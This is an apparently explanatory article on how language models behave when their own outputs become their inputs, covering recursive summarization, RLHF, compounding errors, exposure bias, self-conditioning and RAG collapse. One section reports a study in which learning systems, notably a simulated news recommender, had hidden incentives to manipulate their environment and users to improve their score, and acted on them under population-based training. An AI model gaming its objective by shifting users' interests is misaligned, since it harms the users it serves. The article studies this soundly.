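# Distribution shift when a model's own outputs become its inputs

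## What changes when a model reads its own output?

Many systems built on language models feed part of the model's output back to it as input. For example, to summarize a novel too long for the model to take in at once, a script might split the opening chapters into ten passages and call the model once for each. It then joins the ten summaries and calls the model again to summarize them. In this eleventh call, the model reads its own writing instead of the novelist's.

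That eleventh input may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which may contain only text written by people. If the data does include summaries of summaries, an older model probably wrote the inner ones, since the finished model did not exist when the data was collected. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash predictor that learned from summer data and then encounters snowy roads. The predictor does not cause the snow, whereas in the summarizing chain the model itself produced the unfamiliar text. The paper coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for shifts caused by a model's own outputs or behaviour. Loops of this kind are awkward to study with a fixed dataset, and *WILDS* (2020),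 a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, left them for later work.

Each call whose output goes on to a later call is a *pipeline stage*. An *artifact* is a feature of a text, in style or in fact, that comes from the model and not from the source. If the fourth summary has the heroine burn a letter that she only mislaid, the eleventh call has no means of putting this right, because the passage is no longer in its input. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, show a case from a real chat. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and later asked for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. With the earlier reply still in view, the model carried a UMAP distance setting into the t-SNE code and introduced a bug. Without that reply, the code came out right. An automated judge found carry-over of this general kind in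 about 14% of the 729 replies it checked. (The earlier replies there were logged ChatGPT answers put in the place of the tested model's own, so "own words" is a little loose.)

Model-written text is statistically different enough to count as a shift. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. It could also separate closely related models, distinguishing four sizes of one model family with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%, and a model from its own version before fine-tuning with 96.8% accuracy. So when a model trains on text from an older version of itself, that text differs somewhat from what it would write now.

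The trace a model leaves also depends on whether it wrote the text or only edited it. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the wording is) and variety of vocabulary distinguished model-written text from human writing across eight models and five domains. Text that a model had only edited did not show the same pattern. These results show that model-written text is different, but they don't prove that a summarizer does worse on it.

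Missing information can cause losses that look like the effect of distribution shift. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran math problems through pipelines in which every stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the worst case, gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems. It solved 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. The later stages read model-written text in both versions, so most of the loss came from what earlier stages had left out. The remaining 24-point gap between the pipeline and the single call could have several causes, including unfamiliar text.

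### Inputs, targets and human feedback

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues with the same objective on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good answer. The model reads the prompt, called the *input*, and learns to give the answer, called the *target*.

Text affects a model very differently as training input than as a training target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual practice of masking, in which the training program leaves the prompt's tokens out of the error it tries to reduce, so the model learns to produce answers but not prompts. A clumsy summary in the input therefore teaches the model how to respond to clumsy summaries, whereas using it as a target teaches the model to write them. For conversations,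 Lambert gives two common options. Developers can count only the final reply in the error, which leaves the earlier replies as input, or they can count every assistant reply, which makes each earlier reply both a target and part of the input for later ones.

Many qualities of a good answer are hard to write down, though people can often recognize them when they compare two answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) makes use of this. The standard recipe is the one that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 *labelers*, people paid to write or judge model outputs, and proceeded as follows:

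1. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts of this sort.
2. The model produced several answers to a prompt and labelers ranked them. On these rankings the team trained a *reward model*, a language model altered to give out a single number as its score for an answer.
3. The model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. No labeler supplied judgments at this step.

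The usual reward model rests on a simple formula. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the probability that a person prefers the chosen one is

$$P(y_c > y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of 2 means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ so that the answers labelers actually chose get high probabilities.

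The reward model also reads model output, and it faces a similar problem. It learned from answers by particular versions of the model, and reinforcement learning then changes the model. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep collecting comparisons on the current best version and retrain, although most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised versions. Training examples whose inputs come from the current version of the model are called *on-policy data* ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training).

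### Where the model's text can sit

Sometimes a model reads its own output only at run time and isn't trained on it. For example, someone may give a finished summarizer ten summaries it wrote for one book and read the result. A mistake in those summaries may carry over into the new output, but the model itself doesn't change, so the mistake doesn't affect its work on the next book.

A model's own output can also be part of its input during training, with people providing the target. For example, a summarizer writes ten summaries, and a labeler reads them and writes the summary that should follow. The model then trains on roughly the kind of text it will receive later. In a looser variant, the labeler picks the better of two attempts by the model, so a person still judges quality but can only choose between the attempts the model produced.

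A model's output can also become a training target. For example, a summarizer writes summaries of a thousand books, and its developers fine-tune the next version to reproduce them, so the new version learns the old one's habits. This kind of training can lead to model collapse, the decay of models trained on generation after generation of model output. Sun and colleagues found that a model can also pick up another model's quirks from such data. The practice is still common and often works. Lambert reports that large synthetic datasets, which consist of model-written examples, now give the best fine-tuning results on most tasks. Model collapse comes from training, so people are mistaken when they cite it as a reason to distrust a chain in which a model rereads its own work but no model is trained on it.

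*Self-refinement*, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft, is the clearest run-time case. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a model $\mathcal{M}$ takes a task $x$ and a drafting prompt $p_{\text{gen}}$ and writes a first draft, $y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \| x)$, where $\|$ joins the two texts. The same model then writes feedback on the draft and uses it to write a new one, repeating both steps until a stopping condition is met. The method needs three prompts and no training.

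Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, also mostly fall under run time. Huang and colleagues describe how coding agents such as Claude Code replace the early part of a session with a shorter summary when the session becomes too long for the model to read, a process called *compaction*. They also describe how memory tools store notes in files for later. Agents no longer fall only under run time if developers train them on sessions that contain their own notes, as some researchers now propose.

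*Recursive summarization* repeats the process in the novel example until a single summary remains. Only running such a system, without training on its output, is the run-time case. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) also trained a model to do this, using model-written text as training input and humans to provide the targets. An existing model, typically the best one they had, summarized the parts, and labelers wrote or judged the next-level summary that combined them.

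*Iterated amplification*, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), fits under more than one heading because it uses a model's answers both as input for a person and as material for a training target. The person $H$ starts with a question $Q$ that is too hard to answer alone. $H$ splits it into subquestions, copies of the model $X$ answer those, and $H$ combines the subanswers into an answer $A$. Then $X$ trains on the pair $(Q, A)$. Because $H$ coordinated the work, $A$ ought to be better than anything $X$ would have written by itself.

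To save $H$'s time, Christiano and colleagues trained a second model, $H'$, to imitate $H$. $H'$ reads subanswers from $X$, so its inputs shifted as $X$ changed, and they had to keep updating $H'$ throughout training. This is an example of auto-induced distributional shift, a term introduced two years later.

### Where the term comes from

Krueger and colleagues study any change that a learning system causes in the distribution of its own inputs, a broader category than models rereading their own text. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues distinguish *covariate shift*, a change in which inputs turn up, $P(x)$, from *concept shift*, a change in the right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$. The recommender causes covariate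 shift if inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, and concept shift if a reader grows more interested in a topic because the system keeps showing it. Neither kind of shift is necessarily bad. For example, a working collision alarm changes its own data by preventing collisions.

A learner has an incentive to shift its inputs whenever doing so would improve its score, and the incentive is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent. The danger is that a seemingly innocent change in the training method could make the learner start acting on a hidden incentive. An earlier workshop abstract by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, had already raised this concern about recommenders, without using the word "auto-induced".

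In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both are zero on average, so zero is the best guess for each at the present step. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, which makes the first exactly zero. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it on the next step. A learner that looks ahead should therefore guess just over 0.5 whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25.

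Learners almost never learned to manipulate their environment under ordinary training. They often did when researchers added population-based training with large populations, even though the performance measure was unchanged. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In a simulated news recommender, adding it improved predictions but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Because the simulation was designed to make users' interests drift, it offers evidence about how training methods affect that drift, but little evidence about real readers. A proposed remedy rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own manipulation. It worked well in the simple tests but poorly in the recommender.

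Wu and colleagues used the term for a narrower, unintended effect. (Jan Leike is an author of both papers.) Each of their models trained on inputs that a different model had produced, so its own summaries fell outside what it had trained on. The models had no incentive to cause this shift, because the reinforcement learning treated every summary as a separate task and did not reward a model for writing a low-level summary that made the next level's work easier. Wu and colleagues describe the effect as more severe later in a book and especially at higher levels of summary, but they did not measure it systematically.

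Labelers judged each summary only against the text directly in front of the model, so what counted as a good answer to a given input stayed the same. By that standard, the change looks like covariate shift alone, in Krueger and colleagues' terms. If summaries are judged against the book, the same input can call for a different summary, because a sentence that was reliable when one model wrote it may be false when another did.

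## When does a small error grow, and when does it fade?

Suppose each stage of a pipeline succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened before it, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. The chance that $t$ stages all go right is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to work out how long a chain can get before its success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

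$$H_s(p) = \left\lceil \frac{\ln s}{\ln p} \right\rceil$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, this *horizon length* is 69, so a chain of 99%-reliable steps falls to even odds of success after 69 steps. The horizon is 7 steps at $p = 0.9$ and 693 at $p = 0.999$. When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun used this decline in success to argue that models writing one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues argue more hopefully from the same formula that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

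Both readings rest on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues make only for the algebra. The first is that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step. In practice, accuracy can fall as a task goes on, partly because models make more mistakes after reading their own earlier mistakes. Accuracy can also differ between tasks, which makes the formula too pessimistic. For example, if a model never makes mistakes on half of all tasks and has 98% accuracy per step on the other half, its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but about 62% of 69-step chains succeed instead of 50%.

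The second assumption is that nothing repairs a mistake. This assumption fails when a later stage can detect and correct the mistake, as when a coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the line. Some mistakes also don't matter because no later stage uses the faulty detail.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the formula treats every token as equally risky. They separate *key tokens*, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the surrounding text largely determine. With $k$ key tokens among $n$, their estimate is

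$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1 - e_{\text{key}})^k (1 - e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the two error rates. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. Suppose that key tokens go wrong 1% of the time and other tokens never do. A 1,000-token answer then comes out right about 40% of the time, whereas a 1% error rate on every token would give about 1 chance in 23,000.

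This is a big improvement, but it doesn't eliminate exponential decay. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, a 10,000-token answer succeeds only about 0.01% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues get slower decay by assuming that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing once the main facts are in place. That is plausible for some tasks, but it is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates on the same benchmark.

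### A simple model of drift

The formula $p^t$ also counts any mistake as total failure. After 69 steps at 99% accuracy, the expected number of mistakes is only 0.69, and a book summary with one wrong detail may still be useful. It therefore helps to track the size of an error as well as whether one occurred.

The following model is an illustration and does not come from data on any real system. Let $d(t)$ be the distance, on some scale, between the pipeline's text after $t$ stages and the text it should have produced. Each stage adds a fresh error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the old error by a factor $\lambda$:

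$$d(t+1) = \lambda\, d(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad d(0) = 0.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the outcome depends heavily on $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 20 stages | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | settles at 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | rises by 0.02 a stage |
| 1.1 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 1.15 | grows exponentially |

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the drift settles at $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where each stage removes as much error as it adds. Such a pipeline is *stable*, meaning that its error stays bounded as more stages are added. The error can still be large. With $\lambda = 0.99$ the drift eventually reaches 2.0, twenty times the level for $\lambda = 0.8$. After 20 stages the drift is 0.36, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the 0.40 of a pipeline with no repair. Short experiments therefore provide little evidence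 about whether a pipeline is stable.

Access to the source probably lowers $\lambda$. In the summarizing example from the previous section, a stage that can reread the chapter may detect that the heroine mislaid the letter rather than burning it. Bu and colleagues' math pipelines did much better when every stage had access to the original problem, though that experiment did not separate repairing errors from recovering missing information. Outside checks such as software tests also lower $\lambda$. Summarizing itself lowers it crudely, because a short summary may happen to omit the error.

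$\lambda$ rises when a model builds on an error. If the letter turns up again in a later chapter, a summarizer that has read about the burning may explain the new letter as a forgery, adding a second error. Arbuzov and colleagues describe a similar process within one answer, in which the text after a mistaken key token stays consistent with the mistake, so the answer is fluent but wrong. A model may also copy a pattern from its earlier output, such as a calculation error, because it treats that output as an example to follow.

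In a real pipeline, $\lambda$ will vary with the type of error. A grammatical error may fade within a sentence while a false date persists to the end, so $\lambda$ can be well below 1 for style and close to 1 for facts.

### Where the square comes from

Researchers in *imitation learning* met this problem before language models were common. An imitation learner trains on recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car in a video game, and then does the task itself. The simplest method, *behavior cloning*, is ordinary supervised training, with the state of the game as input and the expert's action as the target. But once the learner is driving, its own actions determine which states it encounters. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learner's losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

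Say that the learner picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the learner's expected total cost over $T$ steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2.$$

The learner has $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, each with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. After that mistake the car may be on the grass, where the expert never drove. The error rate $\varepsilon$ describes only the expert's states, so it guarantees nothing there, and the learner may go wrong at every remaining step. Adding up the possible losses gives at most

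$$\varepsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this comes to about 5 for a task of 100 steps and about 20 for one of 200 steps. A learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would lose only 0.1 and 0.2. The total grows like $T^2$ even if errors only persist and never cause new ones, because the error at each step then rises roughly linearly, as in the drift model with $\lambda = 1$, and the total is the sum of those errors over $T$ steps.

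The result is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do behave this badly. They cite a 2006 example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a learner trains to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item and then has to use its own previous answer. The expected number of mistakes is

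$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

If one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip makes them right again, the chance of a wrong answer follows the drift model exactly, with $\lambda = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, and levels off at one half. So even in this case, the total number of wrong answers grows quadratically only while $\varepsilon T$ is small, and linearly after that. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes a similar ceiling in the bound, which becomes $\min\{T, \varepsilon T^2\}$ up to a constant, since the total loss over $T$ steps can't exceed $T$.

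The bound also takes $\varepsilon$ as given, and $\varepsilon$ may be tiny. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that a learner facing Ross and Bagnell's worst-case problem can match the expert perfectly after a single demonstration.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also showed that the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the states it brings about itself and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Their training method, DAgger, collects the expert's actions in the learner's own states. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with $T^2$.

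Practice on its own summaries may therefore not be enough for a summarizing chain. Without the original passage, even a perfect human editor couldn't correct the error about the burned letter, so $u$ can stay large.

Error growth can be worse when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. A small error is then a distance, which an unstable system can multiply at every step, as in the drift model with $\lambda$ above 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations do not remove this worst case.

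### Exposure bias and self-recovery

Even a single answer from a language model is a chain of this sort, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. In ordinary training, the text so far, called the *prefix*, comes from human writing. This is known as *teacher forcing*. When the model writes by itself, the prefix is its own output. *Exposure bias* is the claim that this mismatch degrades generated text, and does more damage as the text gets longer. The claim dates back to papers from 2015 and 2016 and motivated many attempts to replace teacher forcing.

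In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether exposure bias is serious. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue either a real passage or one it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real passages should be much better, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

The gap was small. For several automatic measures of quality and diversity, they divided the score with real prefixes by the score with the model's own prefixes, and the ratio was about 1.01 or less. In a separate test, they used a large model as the "true" source of text and trained a smaller one on its output, so that they could compare the two models' next-word predictions directly. The smaller model's predictions were about 1% or 2% worse after its own prefixes, and this gap showed no upward trend as prefixes grew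 from 20 tokens to 100. In the first test, the ratio for one diversity measure rose from 1.002 to 1.010 over that range, but the claim had led people to expect a much larger increase.

He and colleagues then replaced 30% of the tokens in the real prefixes with random ones. This lowered quality by about 10%, so the model was sensitive to bad input. However, the drop shrank as the model wrote more text before the part they scored. They called this *self-recovery* and suggested that it might offset exposure bias. In the drift model's terms, $\lambda$ was below 1 for whatever their scores measured.

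They also paid 130 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate continuations from 0 to 5. There were 250 examples for each setting, with five ratings apiece. To keep a bad prefix from influencing the quality rating, workers gave it before seeing the prefix, and then they rated how well the continuation fitted. The results were as follows:

| Prefix length (tokens) | Quality, real prefix | Quality, model's prefix | Fit, real prefix | Fit, model's prefix |
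|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
| 60 | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

The difference in fit is larger, at about 3%, but it doesn't grow with length either.

These experiments are good evidence against a general collapse of fluency, but much weaker evidence about factual accuracy. Workers judged whether the text was grammatical, informative and logical, but nobody checked whether it was true. In one sample, the model continued its own biography of an air vice marshal by saying he was chief flying instructor at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters. The text had become grammatical again, but it would be a poor input for a summarizer. The prefixes were also short by today's standards. He and colleagues warned that exposure bias might be worse in other tasks, and that a model which ignored its prefix completely would pass their test.

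### When training should prevent the problem

In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to doubt the original claim. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so adding up the token-by-token training errors gives the error on whole texts. Teacher forcing therefore minimizes a standard measure of difference,

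$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_D \,\|\, P_\theta),$$

between the distribution of human texts, $P_D$, and the distribution $P_\theta$ from which the model draws when it writes alone. If training succeeded perfectly, the two would be identical and there would be no mismatch left.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains when imperfect training matters. If some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target distribution exactly, next-token training gets close to that distribution with enough data, and the guarantee does not weaken as texts get longer. If no setting does, training can pick a model much worse than the best one available. In the paper's example, the best available model has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ over whole texts, while the trained model's squared error is on the order of $\varepsilon^2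 T$ for texts of length $T$, until it reaches its maximum.

This problem is hard to remove through training. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every training objective that adds up errors token by token can suffer a penalty proportional to the length of the sequence. A different statistical method avoids the penalty in principle but requires too much computation to use. Even for a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do dramatically better if a standard assumption from cryptography holds.

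The reassuring half of this theory also assumes that prompts come from the same distribution in training and in use. This assumption is reasonable for a model continuing a Wikipedia article, but it fails for a summarizer that was trained on human prose and now reads its own summaries.

More recent measurements fit this picture fairly well. Researchers who train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" often report *excess accumulated error*, which *DistillLens* (2026) defines clearly. Let $R(l)$ be the student's total divergence from the teacher over $l$ tokens when it reads its own text, and let $\epsilon(l)$ be its average divergence per token when it reads the teacher's. The excess is

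$$\frac{R(l) - l\,\epsilon(l)}{l\,\epsilon(l)} \times 100\%,$$

which would be zero if the student did equally well on both. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) applied this measure to students that handle images as well as text and found that exposure bias persisted. This isn't surprising, since a small student often can't represent everything its teacher does, and Rohatgi and colleagues give that very situation as an example of a model that cannot match its target.

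The effect also seems to depend on the kind of output. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) studies models that clean up noisy recordings, and reports a considerable drop on every measure when a model reads its own audio tokens instead of correct ones. Some of these models predict several tokens at each moment, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Adding a refinement step closed much of the gap. For translation, *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites work linking exposure bias to unfamiliar subject matter and to hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in the source.

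Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes that errors spread according to how widely the parts of a text depend on each other. In code, most tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, so an error should stay local, whereas in a poem an early error can disrupt the rhyme, imagery and tone of everything after it. The proof doesn't fully establish this difference. It shows that success falls *at most* exponentially with length when dependencies are local and *at least* exponentially when they are dense, but the same curve could satisfy both bounds. The theory also rules out self-recovery by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

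Majumdar's treatment of checking is more useful for pipelines. If a perfect checker inspects the text at intervals and corrects every error, errors can build up only between inspections. In the drift model with $\lambda = 1.1$, a reset every ten stages would keep the drift at or below 0.32, however long the pipeline ran. Such checks are practical for code, where a program can test syntax and types as it goes. For a summary, the checker has to compare the text with the original passage, so the pipeline must keep that passage available.

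## Do models make more mistakes after reading their own mistakes?

The formula for horizon length assumes that a model is as accurate at its hundredth step as at its first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires little skill. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with an integer from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and replies with only the new total. The prompt contains the plan and the knowledge the model needs, so any mistake is in carrying out the steps.

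Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy stayed near-perfect when the whole task was to look up numbers or to add two of them, so the separate operations were not the problem. Accuracy fell slowly when models were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they had to look up the numbers as well.

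Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake could not lower this score by itself. The score still fell as the runs went on.

### Editing the history

This decline could happen because models often do worse on long inputs, whatever the inputs contain, or because a longer history tends to include more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history is fully correct, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from length. Any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors, because the number of turns is the same.

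With a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and larger ones lost less accuracy. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But even in these three, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of wrong replies in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. They explain it by the fact that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes probably continues with another mistake. The same tendency helps models pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

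In the drift model from the previous section, $\lambda = 1$ if an old error only stays in the total. If the error also makes new errors more likely, $\lambda$ is above 1, at least until nearly every turn is wrong.

The running sum is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed agent runs that another team had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). These estimates are loose because they include any agent that kept repeating its mistakes, and because nobody edited the histories to see whether the agents would otherwise have succeeded.

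*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) provides more direct evidence from small models that use tools. After a tool call failed, these models became more likely to make the same call again, apparently because they could copy its text. Error messages that repeated the failed call, as Python's do by default, made the models about twice as likely to try it again. The effect was much stronger after the same call had failed twice.

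### What reduces the effect

*Thinking models*, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer, did far better on the running sum. With thinking turned on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removes old reasoning from the history, so the model starts its reasoning fresh each turn. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that these models avoided the effect by ignoring their mistakes rather than correcting them.

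Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models still got worse as errors in the history increased. This test is weaker evidence, though, because the researchers had to invent flawed reasoning to go with the wrong answers.

They also tried prompting the model to check its last total before each new turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks were so long that the models ran out of room for text sooner, and accuracy then dropped more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

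A *sliding window*, which shows the model only its most recent turns, worked better. The shorter the window, the longer Gemma3-12B stayed accurate. The window can't repair a total that is already wrong, but it hides most of the earlier mistakes. It suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the last total and the dictionary, whereas a coding agent may need a decision from 80 turns ago.

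Thinking doesn't protect models on every task. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong draft solutions and told them to check the drafts before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On ten hard problems from a 2024 math competition, one wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5% and Qwen3-32B's from 65.0% to 41.3%, while GPT-5's hardly changed (88.8% to 88.1%). Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle whose solutions are easy to compare, the models' new answers were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than answers written without it.

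Differences between the tasks may explain why the results for Qwen3 look contradictory. A thinking model could ignore its earlier totals in the running-sum task, but Cheng and colleagues' prompt required it to read the draft. Most of the drafts in their study also came from other models. They chose problems that strong open models sometimes got wrong, so the losses may be smaller on easier problems.

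### Which part of a long task fails?

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of a task separately at every step. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, read 400 records one at a time, and its own replies stayed in the history. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead of adding the numbers.

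The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps across 20 runs, and mistakes in the codes and sums stayed at roughly 0.4% of steps. Errors in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats were now 150 or 300 steps apart and the model began reporting new codes as old ones. The rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind in the history. This suggests a cause besides self-conditioning, although the comparison rests on only five late errors.

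In a follow-up with 200-step runs, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, about halfway through each run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a correct reminder of the count came before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

This agrees with Sinha and colleagues' finding that a model's next answer depends on the answers already in its history, even when they are wrong. But Serval's model carried one error forward unchanged ($\lambda = 1$), while Sinha and colleagues found that old errors led to new ones. The perfect count is consistent with the failures on the running sum, because adding 1 is much easier than looking up a number and adding it.

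A single correction was less reliable. In another experiment, Serval placed irrelevant text before every message, which made the count fail in 15 of 20 runs. After one reminder following the first error, the count stayed wrong permanently in 5 of those 15 runs. It recovered for at least five steps in 8 runs, but 4 of those 8 later failed again. Repeating the reminder before every message prevented all errors in the count, but Serval's script had access to the true count, and a real agent would need another reliable source for it.

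### When a model cites itself

Many questions have no single right answer. On these, a model that reads its own writing may give a narrower range of answers without making any clear mistake. This could happen in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search tool finds relevant documents and the model reads them before it answers. If people publish articles that the model wrote, the search tool may later give those articles back to it as sources.

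Druck and Smith (2026), who work at the marketing firm Graphite Growth, simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse* using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from a set of references. It then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the answer, and the articles became references for the next round. No model trained on this text, so the process differs from model collapse.

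The definition of collapse depended on the type of question. For questions that compare named things, such as the best restaurants in a city, a round had collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same things. For broader questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, a round had collapsed if GPT-5.2 classified all ten pairs of answers it compared as paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. About 8% had already collapsed in the first round, before any self-written article appeared.

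| Design | What changes each round | Simulations | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Self-written articles replace every reference | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | One self-written article replaces one original | 368 | 7% | 87% |
| Search | One self-written article joins a pool, and a search picks ten passages | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

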